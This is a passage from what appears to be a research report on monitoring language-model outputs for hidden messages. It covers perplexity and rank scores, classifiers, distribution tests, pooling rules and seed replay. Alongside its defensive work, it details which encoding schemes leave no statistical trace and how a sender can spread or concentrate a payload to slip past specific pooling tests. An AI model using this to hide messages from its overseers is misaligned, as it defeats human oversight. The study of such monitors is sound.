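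Shportko also offers a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a text. It states that rewriting a text to carry a payload, while preserving its meaning, must increase the text's complexity by about the complexity of the payload. If this held generally, perplexity would have to rise too, at least under a good enough model. But the proof assumes that the original wording can be reconstructed from the new text, and a sender doesn't need to preserve that wording. The sender can replace arbitrary choices in the original with the payload, as in the cold-or-chilly code, so the new text need not be more complex than the old.

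### Token rank

A token's rank is its place when the reference model orders the vocabulary from most to least likely. Rank and surprisal usually rise together, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, their ranks differ while their surprisals are nearly the same. If q gives two words probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, their surprisals differ by less than a hundredth of a bit, but their ranks are 1 and 2. A source that takes the first word 90% of the time has an average rank of 1.1, compared with about 1.5 for a source that samples from q, so average rank reveals the preference.

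This measure stops working if a secret key decides separately at each position which word to favour. The average rank then returns to about 1.5, and counting first words reveals nothing either. This is the same case as the even-odds substitution, which no score computed from the text alone can detect.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compared five scores for telling a model from a *quantized* copy, whose weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. The scores were log-likelihood, average rank, the average logarithm of the rank (log-rank), entropy, and the ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank. In each of 500 trials, they took ten prompts from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 short answers per prompt from each model. Log-rank separated the two models best. With a logarithm, a move from rank 1 to rank 2 counts as much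 as one from 100 to 200, so a few very unlikely words don't dominate the average. The five scores might compare differently for detecting payloads, because quantization changes many probabilities slightly and a sender may do something quite different.

### An honest source also departs from the reference

The reference model is often smaller or older than the source, because the monitor trusts it or has enough compute to run it, so D(p‖q) is above zero even when the source hides nothing. A stronger source picks the right technical term where a weaker reference model would spread its probability over several, and an older reference model gives low probability to names that came into use after its training. The gap varies by subject, so the average score can change when users ask about different things, even if the source stays the same.

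The reference model's error can even reverse the verdict. Suppose again that the reference gives two words equal probability, but the honest source writes the first word 90% of the time because it models the subject better. If a sender uses the choice between the words to carry encrypted bits, each word appears half the time, exactly as the reference predicts. A monitor that compares counts with the reference's probabilities will flag the honest source, at 8 standard deviations over 100 positions, and clear the sender.

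The benign baseline must therefore come from honest outputs of the same source, with similar prompts and the same settings. That baseline would tell the monitor to expect about 90 first words with a standard deviation of 3, and the sender's 50 would be some 13 standard deviations too few. The reference model is still useful for computing the score, but what counts as normal has to be measured. (Average surprisal would be one bit in both cases, so a correct baseline doesn't cure its blind spot.)

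Karvonen and colleagues set their thresholds this way, using calibration runs on trusted hardware pooled across every configuration they consider acceptable. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calibrates an audit of resold models against the variation in the reference model's own answers. The audit detected all 155 model substitutions and rejected none of the 16 honest controls. But it tests a model's recall of obscure facts, including the mistakes it makes repeatedly, so it could miss a sender who hides bits in the wording without changing any facts.

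An owner worried about a tampered server can easily produce outputs without hidden messages from a clean copy of the model. But if the worry is that the model learned to hide messages during training, there may be no clean copy, which is the circularity that Anwar and colleagues described.

### Trained classifiers and unfamiliar encoders

The monitor can train a classifier to separate texts with payloads from texts without them, instead of choosing a score. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 60 methods for detecting hidden messages in text. Most of the newer ones adapt a pre-trained model, especially BERT, a 2018 language model commonly used for classification. Few detectors so far are built on today's large models, although most of the hiding methods already work with them.

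Reported accuracies usually assume a well-informed monitor. *TI-StegoAlign*, for example, trains detectors separately for each hiding method and each kind of text, on 10,000 pairs of clean and payload-carrying texts. A real monitor would seldom have that many examples from its opponent's encoder.

Even that wouldn't help against some encoders. Four of the six provably secure methods in a comparison by Yan and colleagues leave the model's distribution unchanged at every step, so D is zero for anyone who sees only the text. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), which introduces one of the four, reports that fine-tuned detectors scored about 50% on that method's output, no better than guessing.

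In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) report the most informative recent test of likelihood-based detection. They generated 160 clean answers with two open models of about seven billion parameters and hid payloads in them by several methods. In the rank method, a key splits the eight most likely tokens at each position into two groups, and the choice of group carries one bit. In the synonym method, the sender swaps words in a finished answer according to a shared codebook. A third method inserted invisible characters, which a simple scan always found.

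Their detector is a logistic regression on 17 features. Ten come from two smaller models and include the mean and variance of the tokens' log-probabilities and the share of unusually improbable tokens. Five compare the two models' scores, and the last two concern meaning. The likelihood features alone gave an AUROC of 0.891 over all the attacks, compared with 0.897 for the full set of 17.

Of the two methods of hiding messages in words, rank encoding was much easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.986 compared with 0.725 for synonym encoding. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the detector flagged 51 of 104 rank-encoded texts, 1 of 104 synonym-encoded texts and 1 of 104 clean texts. A classifier trained only on synonym encoding did barely better on those texts, with an AUROC of 0.738, so the features seem to limit detection more than the training does. Rank encoding also hid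 much more data, with one bit in every token and roughly 60 to 270 bits per answer, compared with one to four bits per answer for synonym encoding.

Pooling might still detect synonym encoding if the monitor used a looser threshold. Pooling the strict alarms wouldn't help, because clean and synonym-encoded texts trigger them equally often. At a looser threshold, the detector flagged 35 of 104 clean texts and at least 72 of 104 synonym-encoded ones. These rates are useless for judging a single output, but if they held for independent outputs of one source, counting flags over about 20 outputs would give a better than even chance of detection with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. Dimgba and Williams didn't test this.

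They also didn't test an unfamiliar encoder. Each round of testing held back one topic, but the training data always included every hiding method, and they say other encoders need independent evaluation. How well likelihood-based detectors transfer to new encoders is therefore an open question. One experiment suggests that checks built around a known scheme may miss messages hidden another way. Tailor and colleagues told models to hide messages as binary code and first looked for literal binary digits. They found none in 400 texts by Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the model itself recovered the message from 331 of them. It had used other patterns, such as odd and even word lengths. The study reports no likelihood scores for these texts, so it's unclear whether a reference model would have scored them as unusual.

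### Comparing whole distributions

A monitor can also test whether two collections of outputs come from the same distribution, without choosing a single number to measure in each output. Two papers present such tests for language models. Both tests are meant to detect whether a company that sells access to a model has secretly substituted or altered it, and neither paper applies its test to hidden messages.

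Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, need no probabilities from any model. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference, several times each, and measures how similar the answers are. The similarity function is called a kernel. Their best one simply counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test statistic is the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

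MMD = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

If both groups come from the same distribution, answers are as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. The auditor repeats the calculation on pairs of samples drawn from the reference to learn how large a value chance can produce.

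The choice of kernel matters for the same reason as the choice of score. A kernel that counts only identical answers can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but in small samples hardly any two answers are identical. A kernel that counts the positions where two answers match can't detect every difference, but it needed far fewer samples. With 25 prompts, ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt, and a 5% false-alarm rate, a test using this kernel detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

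Repeated prompts are hard for a monitor to rely on, because ordinary traffic rarely contains the same question ten times and a dishonest operator who notices the repetition can answer those queries honestly. The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by taking only one answer per prompt from the service. A local copy of the genuine model answers the same prompt 100 times, and the auditor computes a log-rank score for each of the 101 answers. The auditor then calculates the percentile of the service's answer, which is the share of reference answers that score below it, with ties broken at random.

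If the service runs the genuine model, its percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for poems and facts alike. The auditor collects 100 of them, one for each prompt, and sorts them as r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

A large value can mean that the scores are too high, too low, or clustered in the middle or at the extremes. An average of the percentiles could miss this clustering. Testing 100 answers from the service requires 10,000 reference answers.

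Zhu and colleagues varied the share of queries that the service sent to an altered model, and averaged the chance of detection over all shares from none to all. For three models quantized to 4 bits, the rank-based test averaged 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59, while the MMD test averaged 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 with the same number of queries. For 8-bit versions, the rank-based test averaged 0.049 on two of the models, about its 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.13 on the third. When the service secretly added instructions meant to disable the model's safeguards, the average was between 0.86 and 0.90.

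Harmless differences can also trigger these tests. On one commercial service, the MMD test raised an alarm in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. That shifted every later character by one place, so almost none matched. With the space restored, the alarm rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test's rate stayed below 20% throughout.

A rejection shows only that the source differs from the reference. Watermarks are the closest thing to a payload in either set of experiments, but they are easier to detect in one respect. The kind that Gao and colleagues tested uses a fixed key to make certain words more likely, so repeated answers to one prompt are all biased in the same way. An encrypted payload is different every time, so over many answers the monitor can detect only the distortion that remains after averaging over all possible payloads.

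## How should the scores of many outputs be combined?

The monitor has to combine the outputs' scores into one decision. Adding log-likelihood ratios is best only if the monitor knows how a payload changes the scores. Usually, the monitor doesn't even know whether the hiding is dense (a little in every output) or sparse (a lot in a few). A rule that works well against dense hiding can miss sparse hiding almost completely, and vice versa.

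### Ker's model

In Ker's model, the sender fills a proportion *p* of each of a fraction *r* of *N* objects, and rp is fixed at *B*, the payload as a share of the whole batch's capacity. The monitor has a detector that estimates how full each object is, with some random error. Write ψ for the curve that these errors follow in innocent objects. Ker assumes that a payload slides the curve along by *p* without changing its shape. (Of the two image detectors he plotted, one behaved roughly like this up to about 80% of capacity, and the other fitted less well.) The estimate for a randomly chosen object then has the density

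f(x) = (1 − r) ψ(x) + r ψ(x − p)

The monitor knows neither *r* nor *p* in this mixture. To compare pooling rules, Ker sets each rule's threshold so that the rule misses half of the senders who hide messages, then calculates how often it would wrongly flag an innocent sender.

The simplest rule he studied is the sign test, which counts the estimates above zero. If the detector's errors are symmetric, about half of the estimates from an innocent batch will be positive, whatever the exact shape of ψ. At a 50% miss rate,

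false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ( 2√N · B · (Ψ(p) − ½) / p )

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, and Ψ(p) is the probability that an innocent object's estimate falls below *p*. The sign test's weakness is that it gives estimates of 0.1% and 100% equal weight.

Suppose there are 1,000 images, B is 0.01, and the errors follow a distribution that Ker considers typical, a Student t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.01, which looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails. If the sender fills 1% of every image, the formula implies that about 79% of the estimates will be positive, which is 18 standard deviations above the expected half. If he fills ten images completely, about 505 estimates will be positive instead of 500. To catch him half the time, a monitor would have to accept a false-alarm rate of 38%. A sender who expects a sign test should therefore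 put the whole message into as few images as possible.

Averaging the estimates removes this weakness. The expected average is rp = B however the sender splits the payload, so he gains nothing by concentrating it or by spreading it. But the average is vulnerable to heavy tails, because a single innocent object with a huge error can move it a long way. If the chance of an error larger than *x* falls as x^(−ν), then

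false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(√N · B / k), if ν > 2

false-alarm rate = 1 − F_ν(N^(1 − 1/ν) · B / k), if 1 < ν < 2

where *k* reflects the spread of the errors and F_ν is the cumulative probability of a heavy-tailed relative of the bell curve. Ker's detector had a ν of about 1.61 on his images. At that value, making the average twice as precise takes about six times as many images, where a thin-tailed detector would need four. The false-alarm rate also falls more slowly. With thin tails it drops exponentially as the batch grows, but with ν below 2 it eventually drops only as a power of *N*.

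Ker's most elaborate rule is the *generalized likelihood-ratio test*. The monitor finds the values of *r* and *p* that make the observed estimates most probable, and compares that probability with the one for an innocent batch:

ℓ = ln( L(r̂, p̂) / L(0, 0) )

Here *L* is the likelihood, the probability density of all the estimates together, and r̂ and p̂ are the best-fitting values. This test uses the size of every estimate without letting the largest ones dominate. For a small payload spread evenly, and errors that follow a t-distribution with scale λ, its expected value is about

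(N B² / 2λ²) · (ν + 1)/(ν + 3)

Heavy tails hardly matter here, since lowering ν from 3 to 1.61 reduces the result by only about 15%.

The test has practical drawbacks. The monitor has to know ψ. No formula gives r̂ and p̂, so they have to be found numerically, and the search can settle on the wrong peak of the likelihood. The usual theorem for setting the threshold doesn't apply, because r = 0 lies at the edge of the possible values. Ker instead set the threshold by simulating 2,500 innocent batches and fitting a curve to the results. Against this test, the sender should spread the payload over everything when *B* is very small and concentrate it as much as he can when *B* is above a certain size. In Ker's numerical example the switch comes somewhere between 0.1% and 0.5% of capacity, and an intermediate split is never best.

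### The test on 14,000 photographs

Ker tested these rules on 14,000 greyscale photographs. He hid messages by least-significant-bit replacement, which overwrites the last binary digit of pixel values. He also tested a fourth rule, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the estimates by absolute value and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Payloads were 1%, 0.3% or 0.1% of total capacity, and batches ranged from 10 to 4,000 images. For each setting, he tried up to 11 ways of splitting the payload and simulated 1,000 batches for each way.

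No rule worked well on small batches with small payloads, such as 10 images at 1%, 100 images at 0.3% or 1,000 images at 0.1%, but detection improved rapidly with more images. In all three cases N × B² is about 0.001, which fits the theory that a payload rate about a third as large needs roughly ten times as many images.

The average was generally the best rule over the range that Ker tested. The sign and signed-rank tests did very well against a sender who spread his payload thinly, and poorly otherwise. The likelihood-ratio test improved with batch size and seemed likely to overtake the average. Ker says that further results he doesn't show confirm this emphatically. Against the likelihood-ratio test, the sender did best by concentrating the payload, though at 0.1% an even spread was starting to look attractive too.

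Ker extrapolated some of the lowest false-alarm rates, which go down to about 1 in 100 million. He simulated 10,000 innocent batches of each size, too few to observe such rare events, so he fitted the theoretical curves and read the rates from those. The average also did better than the heavy-tail formula suggests, with false alarms falling very fast once detection became reliable. This may be because he drew every batch from the same 14,000 images, so no error could exceed the largest one in that collection. The result holds only where the detector is unbiased, because, as Ker warned, a small constant bias looks exactly like dense hiding.

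### A thousand outputs, dense and sparse

An invented example with thin tails makes the trade-off easier to see. The scores of harmless outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the monitor pools 1,000 independent outputs, and it accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 for the whole batch. (All the figures in this example are arithmetic, and nobody has measured them on a model.)

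If a dense sender shifts every score by 0.2, the pooled mean moves by 0.2 × √1000, or 6.3 standard errors. The threshold is 3.09 standard errors, so the monitor catches this sender 99.9% of the time. The largest single score is almost useless for detecting this sender, because it averages about 3.2 in an honest batch and the sender raises it only to 3.4.

Suppose a sparse sender shifts ten scores by 6 and leaves the other 990 alone. The mean moves by only 60/√1000, or 1.9 standard errors, so a monitor that uses the mean catches the sender 12% of the time. But a score of 6 is very unusual on its own. A monitor that looks only at the largest score can set its threshold at 4.75, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1 in a million for each output and 1 in 1,000 for the batch. Each of the ten shifted scores then has an 89% chance of crossing the threshold, and the chance that all ten stay below it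 is about 1 in 5 billion.

If the shift is proportional to the payload, the dense sender hides more than the sparse one, since his shifts add up to 200 and the sparse sender's add up to 60. To hide as much, the sparse sender would have to shift ten scores by 20 each, and the mean would again move by 6.3 standard errors, as Ker's model predicts. A monitor that uses the mean therefore misses the sparse sender because he hides less, and concentrating the payload gives him no extra protection. Using the mean is a mistake here because the monitor would find overwhelming evidence if it looked at the outputs one at a time.

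### Combining p-values

General statistical methods for combining scores start from each output's *p-value*, the probability that an honest output would score at least as high. In the example, a score of 2 has a p-value of about 0.023. P-values put different kinds of score on one scale, so a monitor can combine evidence from a poem scored by surprisal and a tool call scored another way.

*Stouffer's method* converts each p-value back to a position z on the standard bell curve and computes

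Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / √n

In the example this is just the pooled mean in units of its standard error. *Fisher's method* adds logarithms instead:

F = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

For an honest source, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. With 1,000 outputs, its mean is 2,000 and its standard deviation is 63. A typical output adds 2 to the total, while an output shifted by 6 adds about 42. Ten such outputs therefore move F by 6.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.9 standard errors for the mean.

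The *minimum p-value* rule flags the batch if the smallest p-value is below the permitted false-alarm rate divided by *n*. This is equivalent to applying the corrected threshold to the largest score. A compromise is to count the outputs that score above a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 3, a batch with no hidden messages has 1.35 such outputs on average and seven or more about once in 2,000 batches, so seven is a safe threshold for the count.

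| What the sender does | Stouffer (mean) | Fisher | Seven or more scores above 3 | Minimum p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts all 1,000 scores by 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Shifts 50 scores by 2 | 53% | 96% | 83% | 14% |
| Shifts 10 scores by 6 | 12% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Shifts 2 scores by 6 | 0.3% | 3% | 1% | 99% |

The table gives each rule's chance of detection. Fisher's method does best overall and fails only against the sender who uses two outputs. Its success depends on how far the scores shift in this example and on the p-values staying accurate far into the tail.

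Very small p-values are hard to estimate accurately. On a bell curve, a score six standard deviations above the mean has a p-value of about 1 in a billion. On the heavy-tailed curve that Ker found typical, about one innocent image in 75 has an estimate at least six times the scale. A monitor that assumed a bell curve for those images would accuse nearly everyone, whether it used Fisher's method or the minimum p-value. It could instead calculate p-values directly from a collection of harmless outputs, but 10,000 outputs can't justify a p-value much below 1 in 10,000, and the minimum p-value rule in the example needs 1 in a million. Stouffer's method is less sensitive to these errors, since an output with a p-value of 1 in 10,000 adds only 3.7 to a sum whose standard deviation is 32.

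Counting scores above a cut-off raises the question of where to put the cut-off. *Higher criticism* tries them all. The monitor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₙ₎, and computes

HC = max over i of √n · ( i/n − p₍ᵢ₎ ) / √( p₍ᵢ₎ (1 − p₍ᵢ₎) )

For each cut-off, the expression measures how far the number of outputs scoring above it exceeds the number expected from an honest source, in standard deviations. With the sender who shifts 50 scores by 2, about 9 outputs score above 3, compared with 1.35 expected from an honest source, an excess of 6.8 standard deviations. With the dense sender, the best cut-off is near 0.3. About 460 outputs score above it, compared with 382 expected from an honest source. That excess is 5.1 standard deviations, somewhat less than the 6.3 obtained using the mean.

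The search also gives an honest batch many chances to look unusual, and the smallest p-values cause the most trouble. Among 1,000 honest outputs, there is about a 1% chance that at least one has a p-value of 1 in 100,000 or less, and that one output is enough to raise HC to at least 9.9. In practice, the monitor would ignore p-values below about 1/n and set the threshold by simulating honest batches. Higher criticism is most useful when the monitor expects a moderate number of moderately unusual outputs but doesn't know how many.

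### Running several rules at once

The mean and the minimum p-value fail against different senders, so a monitor might run both and flag the source if either raises an alarm. If each rule has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the combined rate can be as high as 2 in 1,000. Setting each rule's rate to 1 in 2,000 keeps the combined rate to at most 1 in 1,000. This works even though the rules use the same data, because the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

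Using two rules instead of one raises the threshold for the mean from 3.09 to 3.29, so a 50% chance of detection takes only about 13% more outputs. With five rules, it takes about 31% more. The dense sender and the one who uses ten outputs still have almost no chance of escaping detection. But a pair of rules that covers both extremes can miss senders between them. The mean and the minimum p-value together catch the sender with 50 slightly unusual outputs only about half the time, whereas Fisher's method alone catches him 96% of the time.

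The correction works only if the monitor chooses the rules beforehand. If the monitor tries a dozen statistics on a suspicious source and reports the most striking one, nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate.

### When the monitor knows how the payload is spread

As in the earlier example of open and factual prompts, the best test gives more weight to the outputs where hiding would show. If the monitor knows how much each score should shift, a *matched filter* sets those weights. For independent bell-curve scores with a standard deviation of 1 and expected shifts μ₁ to μₙ, the filter is

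M = ( μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + … + μₙxₙ ) / √( μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₙ² )

The monitor can add up the scores after weighting each one by μᵢ, the shift it expects hiding to cause in output i, measured in standard deviations. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, this is equivalent to the log-likelihood-ratio test. When the expected shifts are correct, a hiding source moves the weighted sum by √(μ₁² + … + μₙ²) standard deviations. If half of 1,000 outputs shift by 0.3 and half by 0.1, the weighted sum moves by 7.1 standard deviations, compared with 6.3 for the plain mean. If a sender uses only ten of the 1,000 outputs and shifts each by 6, the weighted sum moves by 19 when the monitor knows which ten, compared with 1.9 for the plain mean. But if the monitor gives all the weight to ten other outputs, the weighted sum doesn't shift at all.

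Cogranne, Sedighi and Fridrich (2017), in *Practical Strategies for Content-Adaptive Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, derived this filter for images, some of which hide a payload better than others. They treated the problem as a contest in which the monitor knows how the sender spreads the payload and uses the best possible test, and the sender chooses the spread that weakens that test most.

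Monitors that didn't know how the sender had spread the payload across images had usually averaged the scores. In *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG*, Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019) asked whether a monitor could do better by learning from several likely spreading strategies, without being told which one the sender had used. Of the six strategies they tested, one fills as few images as possible, one spreads the payload evenly over all of them, and one spreads it over half. The other three adapt to the images, for example by making each image contribute the same KL divergence.

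Their pooler turns the scores of a batch into a smooth histogram with 100 points and computes a weighted sum of the points. It learns the weights from examples of clean batches and batches that carry a payload. Steadily rising weights would make it behave like an average, and weights that jump from zero to one would make it count the scores above a cut-off, so training can produce either rule or something in between. The experiment used 10,000 photographs in batches of 2 to 200, with an average payload of 0.1 bits per coefficient (one of the numbers that a JPEG file uses to store a picture).

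Averaged over the six strategies, the learned pooler's error was about 2 percentage points lower than that of the mean or the maximum. It came within 0.8 points of the error of a pooler trained and tested on the sender's actual strategy. This small gain suggests the plain mean is hard to beat when the monitor has to allow for many strategies. The test also somewhat favored the learned pooler, because Zakaria and colleagues used only the strategies, average payload and batch size it had been trained on. Their error measure weights false alarms and misses equally, so it provides little information about performance at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

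The sender's choice of strategy mattered more than the monitor's choice of pooler. Filling as few images as possible was the easiest strategy to detect, with almost no errors from ten images upwards. Equalising KL divergence across images was the hardest, and the learned pooler detected it reliably only at about 100 images. A matched filter also loses its advantage against this strategy if the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, because equal divergence then means equal shifts, and the best weights are all the same.

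This seems to contradict Ker's finding that concentration often helps the sender. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments used different hiding methods. Ker assumed that a detector's response grows in proportion to the payload. The 2019 experiment used J-UNIWARD, which mainly alters the busiest parts of an image, where changes are hardest to notice. A small payload fits into those parts, but a sender who fills a whole image has to use the smooth parts too. A monitor can't use either result to predict which strategy senders will choose in text.

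Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2025), in *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis*, replaced the histogram with a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) that takes all the detector scores of a batch as input. They report that it is more accurate than earlier poolers. A monitor can also train it to work when the batch size and payload are unknown, whereas Zakaria and colleagues held both fixed. This would suit someone monitoring accounts or servers, where traffic doesn't arrive in batches of a standard size. But a learned pooler, like a trained classifier, needs payload-carrying examples that a monitor of language models may not have.

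### What has been tried on text

There appears to be no published comparison of pooling rules on messages hidden by language models. The formulas carry over to language-model text because they use only the scores, but the rules may rank differently. Their ranking depends on how heavy the tails of the score distribution are, how the sender spreads the payload across outputs and how independent the outputs are. Nobody has measured these together for language-model text.

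The closest evidence comes from a control experiment in *STEALTH* (2026), a paper mainly about a new way to hide messages. The control uses arithmetic coding, in which the payload replaces the random number that picks each token. *STEALTH* deliberately ran the coder at a coarse 12-bit precision so that rounding would distort the probabilities of rare tokens. It had three open models write short comments on news articles and tried to distinguish the comments written with the coder from ordinary ones.

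Individual comments were hard to classify. A fine-tuned classifier that had only the text reached an AUROC of at most 0.585, and detectors that also had the source's own probabilities reached 0.67. A pooled test counted the tokens in the whole collection with a probability below about 1 in 4 billion. The count was 385 standard deviations above the number expected from honest sampling. An honest source would produce fewer than two such tokens in about 880,000, so a few hundred are enough to give a figure that large.

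The pooled test used a different measurement as well as more text, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling. Simply averaging the per-comment scores might have been enough to detect the hidden messages. If those scores followed bell curves, an AUROC of 0.67 would correspond to a shift of 0.62 standard deviations, and about 25 comments would give an even chance of detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. At a more realistic 32-bit precision, the pooled count was only about 2 standard deviations from its expected value. The same test also flagged a widely used sampler that hides no messages, at 6.4 standard deviations, because of a rounding flaw in the sampler's software.

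Testing one long text is also a form of pooling, and a much older result from such tests is close to what the theory of adding evidence predicts. *Applying statistical methods to text steganography* (2011) reports that a detector from before the era of language models was 97.65% accurate on 10 kilobytes of text and 99.69% accurate on 20 kilobytes. The error rate therefore fell from 2.35% to 0.31%. If the evidence were independent and followed a bell curve, doubling it would reduce the error rate to 0.25%. Ker tried the equivalent with images, joining a whole batch into one large picture, and found it slightly worse than averaging.

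On social media, researchers have started to look at the user as well as the single post. *GSDFuse* (2025) lists fragmented text and sparse hiding among the main obstacles to detection on these platforms. In *UP4LS*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) build a profile of each user from attributes such as writing habits and combine it with the features of the text under test. They report that this improves existing detectors, most of all when few of the posts carry a payload. The profile helps the detector judge what is normal for that user, but *UP4LS* still classifies each post separately and doesn't combine the scores of all the user's posts, as a pooled test would.

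### Estimating the share instead of testing for it

Ker's mixture formula also lets a monitor estimate *r*, the share of outputs that carry a payload, without identifying any of them. The same idea can estimate what share of a large body of text AI wrote. Suppose that a detector flags a proportion *a* of clean outputs and a proportion *b* of outputs with a payload. If it flags a proportion *m* of a mixed collection, then

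r = (m − a) / (b − a)

The detector can be quite poor at judging single outputs. For example, the detector of Dimgba and Williams at its looser threshold has *a* = 33.7% and, for synonym encoding, *b* = 69.2%. If it flagged 372 of a source's 1,000 outputs, the estimated share would be about 10%. With 1,000 independent outputs, the standard error from sampling is about 4 percentage points, which more outputs would reduce. But the clean rate was estimated from only 104 texts, which adds a standard error of about 13 points however many outputs the monitor collects. An estimate of 10% would therefore be compatible with a source that hides nothing.

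Methods that estimate the share of AI-written text compare human writing with machine writing. A monitor of language models often has to compare a model's ordinary outputs with outputs of the same model that carry a hidden message, and these may differ far less than human and machine writing do. Dimgba and Williams point out that a method's success at the first task doesn't show that it will work for the second.

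## What changes when the monitor can rerun the model?

The scores described so far treat each choice of token as random. But a server owner who has recorded the seed can *replay* the request and see which token the sampler should have picked. A different token is then evidence of tampering, even if it is plausible in context.

### One word, replayed

Under the Gumbel-max trick, the sampler picks

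t* = the token i with the largest value of ln p_i + g_i

Here p_i is the token's probability and g_i is its random number, which depends only on the seed and the position in the text. Suppose that three words can follow "The morning was", with these invented values:

| Word | Probability | Log of probability | Random number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.09 | −0.42 |
| chilly | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.03 | −0.17 |
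| grey | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.51 | −1.79 |

"Chilly" has the largest sum, so an honest server has to print it, although "cold" is twice as likely. If a server printed "cold" instead, no perplexity filter would flag it, because "cold" is the most probable word. Replay would show that the sum for "cold" is 0.25 lower than the sum for "chilly".

In the even-odds substitution, the sender's choice differs half the time from the one the seed would produce. After ten such choices, the chance that all of them match is about 1 in 1,000.

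Most tokens in real text are nearly certain, so a monitor has fewer chances to detect a deviation. Karvonen and colleagues had a server sample correctly from its model but with a different seed from the one it declared. The resulting text follows the model's distribution, so D is zero for anyone who lacks the seed. But 15% of the tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, differed from those the declared seed would produce, as did 24% of those from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. For the Qwen model, 100 tokens were enough to tell the wrong seed from the right one with an AUROC of 0.9999. A hiding method that keeps the model's probabilities but replaces the seed's random numbers with a payload should cause the same kind of mismatch, if it does so throughout the text.

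The monitor feeds the served text through the model in a single pass to get the probabilities at each position, given the words that the server actually sent. It then applies the recorded random numbers. If the monitor instead let the model write its own version and compared the two texts, nearly everything after the first difference would differ too, because the model would be continuing a different text. The single pass also handles all the positions at once, so the model typically processes 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second as when it writes, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

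### Why honest servers sometimes disagree

A computer rounds the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A language model performs billions of such operations, and their order can change with the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the server processes together. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers.

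*Mixture-of-experts* models have another source of variation. They send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny numerical change can alter which experts are chosen. In some systems, the choice also depends on the other requests in the batch.

These differences rarely matter unless two tokens are almost tied. If "cold" had a random number of 0.33 in the example, its sum would be within 0.01 of that of "chilly", and a small rounding difference could reverse the order. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured how often this happens by replaying 250 harmless responses, of up to 512 tokens each, from each of four open models:

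| Model | Type | Tokens that differ on replay | Responses with at least one difference | Average differences per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

A monitor that flagged any response with a mismatch would therefore flag between two-fifths and nine-tenths of harmless responses. Server load can't explain these rates, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran one request at a time. The two mixture-of-experts models had three to four times the mismatch rate of the two dense models, which use the whole network for every token. They suggest expert routing as the reason for this difference, but only as a hypothesis, because the four models also differ in family and software.

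The rate depends on the hardware and software as well as the model. When Karvonen and colleagues generated and checked text from Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same type of chip with the same software, almost every token matched. With another type of chip, 97% matched, and with a different software library, 95% did. Their general claim that over 98% of tokens match is therefore too high for some honest setups. Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove much of the variation on fixed hardware, but many operators use several types of chip.

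Mismatches are also unevenly spread across responses. If they fell at random over equally long responses, an average of 4.61 per response would leave about 1% of responses without any. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 25% had none. Short responses probably account for some of this, and some prompts may produce more near-ties than others. A monitor that treated every token as an equal and independent observation would underestimate how much totals vary among honest responses.

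### Scoring a mismatch

Since some mismatches are innocent, the monitor needs to know how hard each one is to explain by rounding. Rinberg and colleagues define the *fixed-seed likelihood* of a token as the probability that the recorded seed would have produced it, given the numerical variation that honest hardware shows. They estimate it by treating that variation as a bell curve. In the simplified form that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use, the score is

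score = ln Φ( −Δ / (s√2) )

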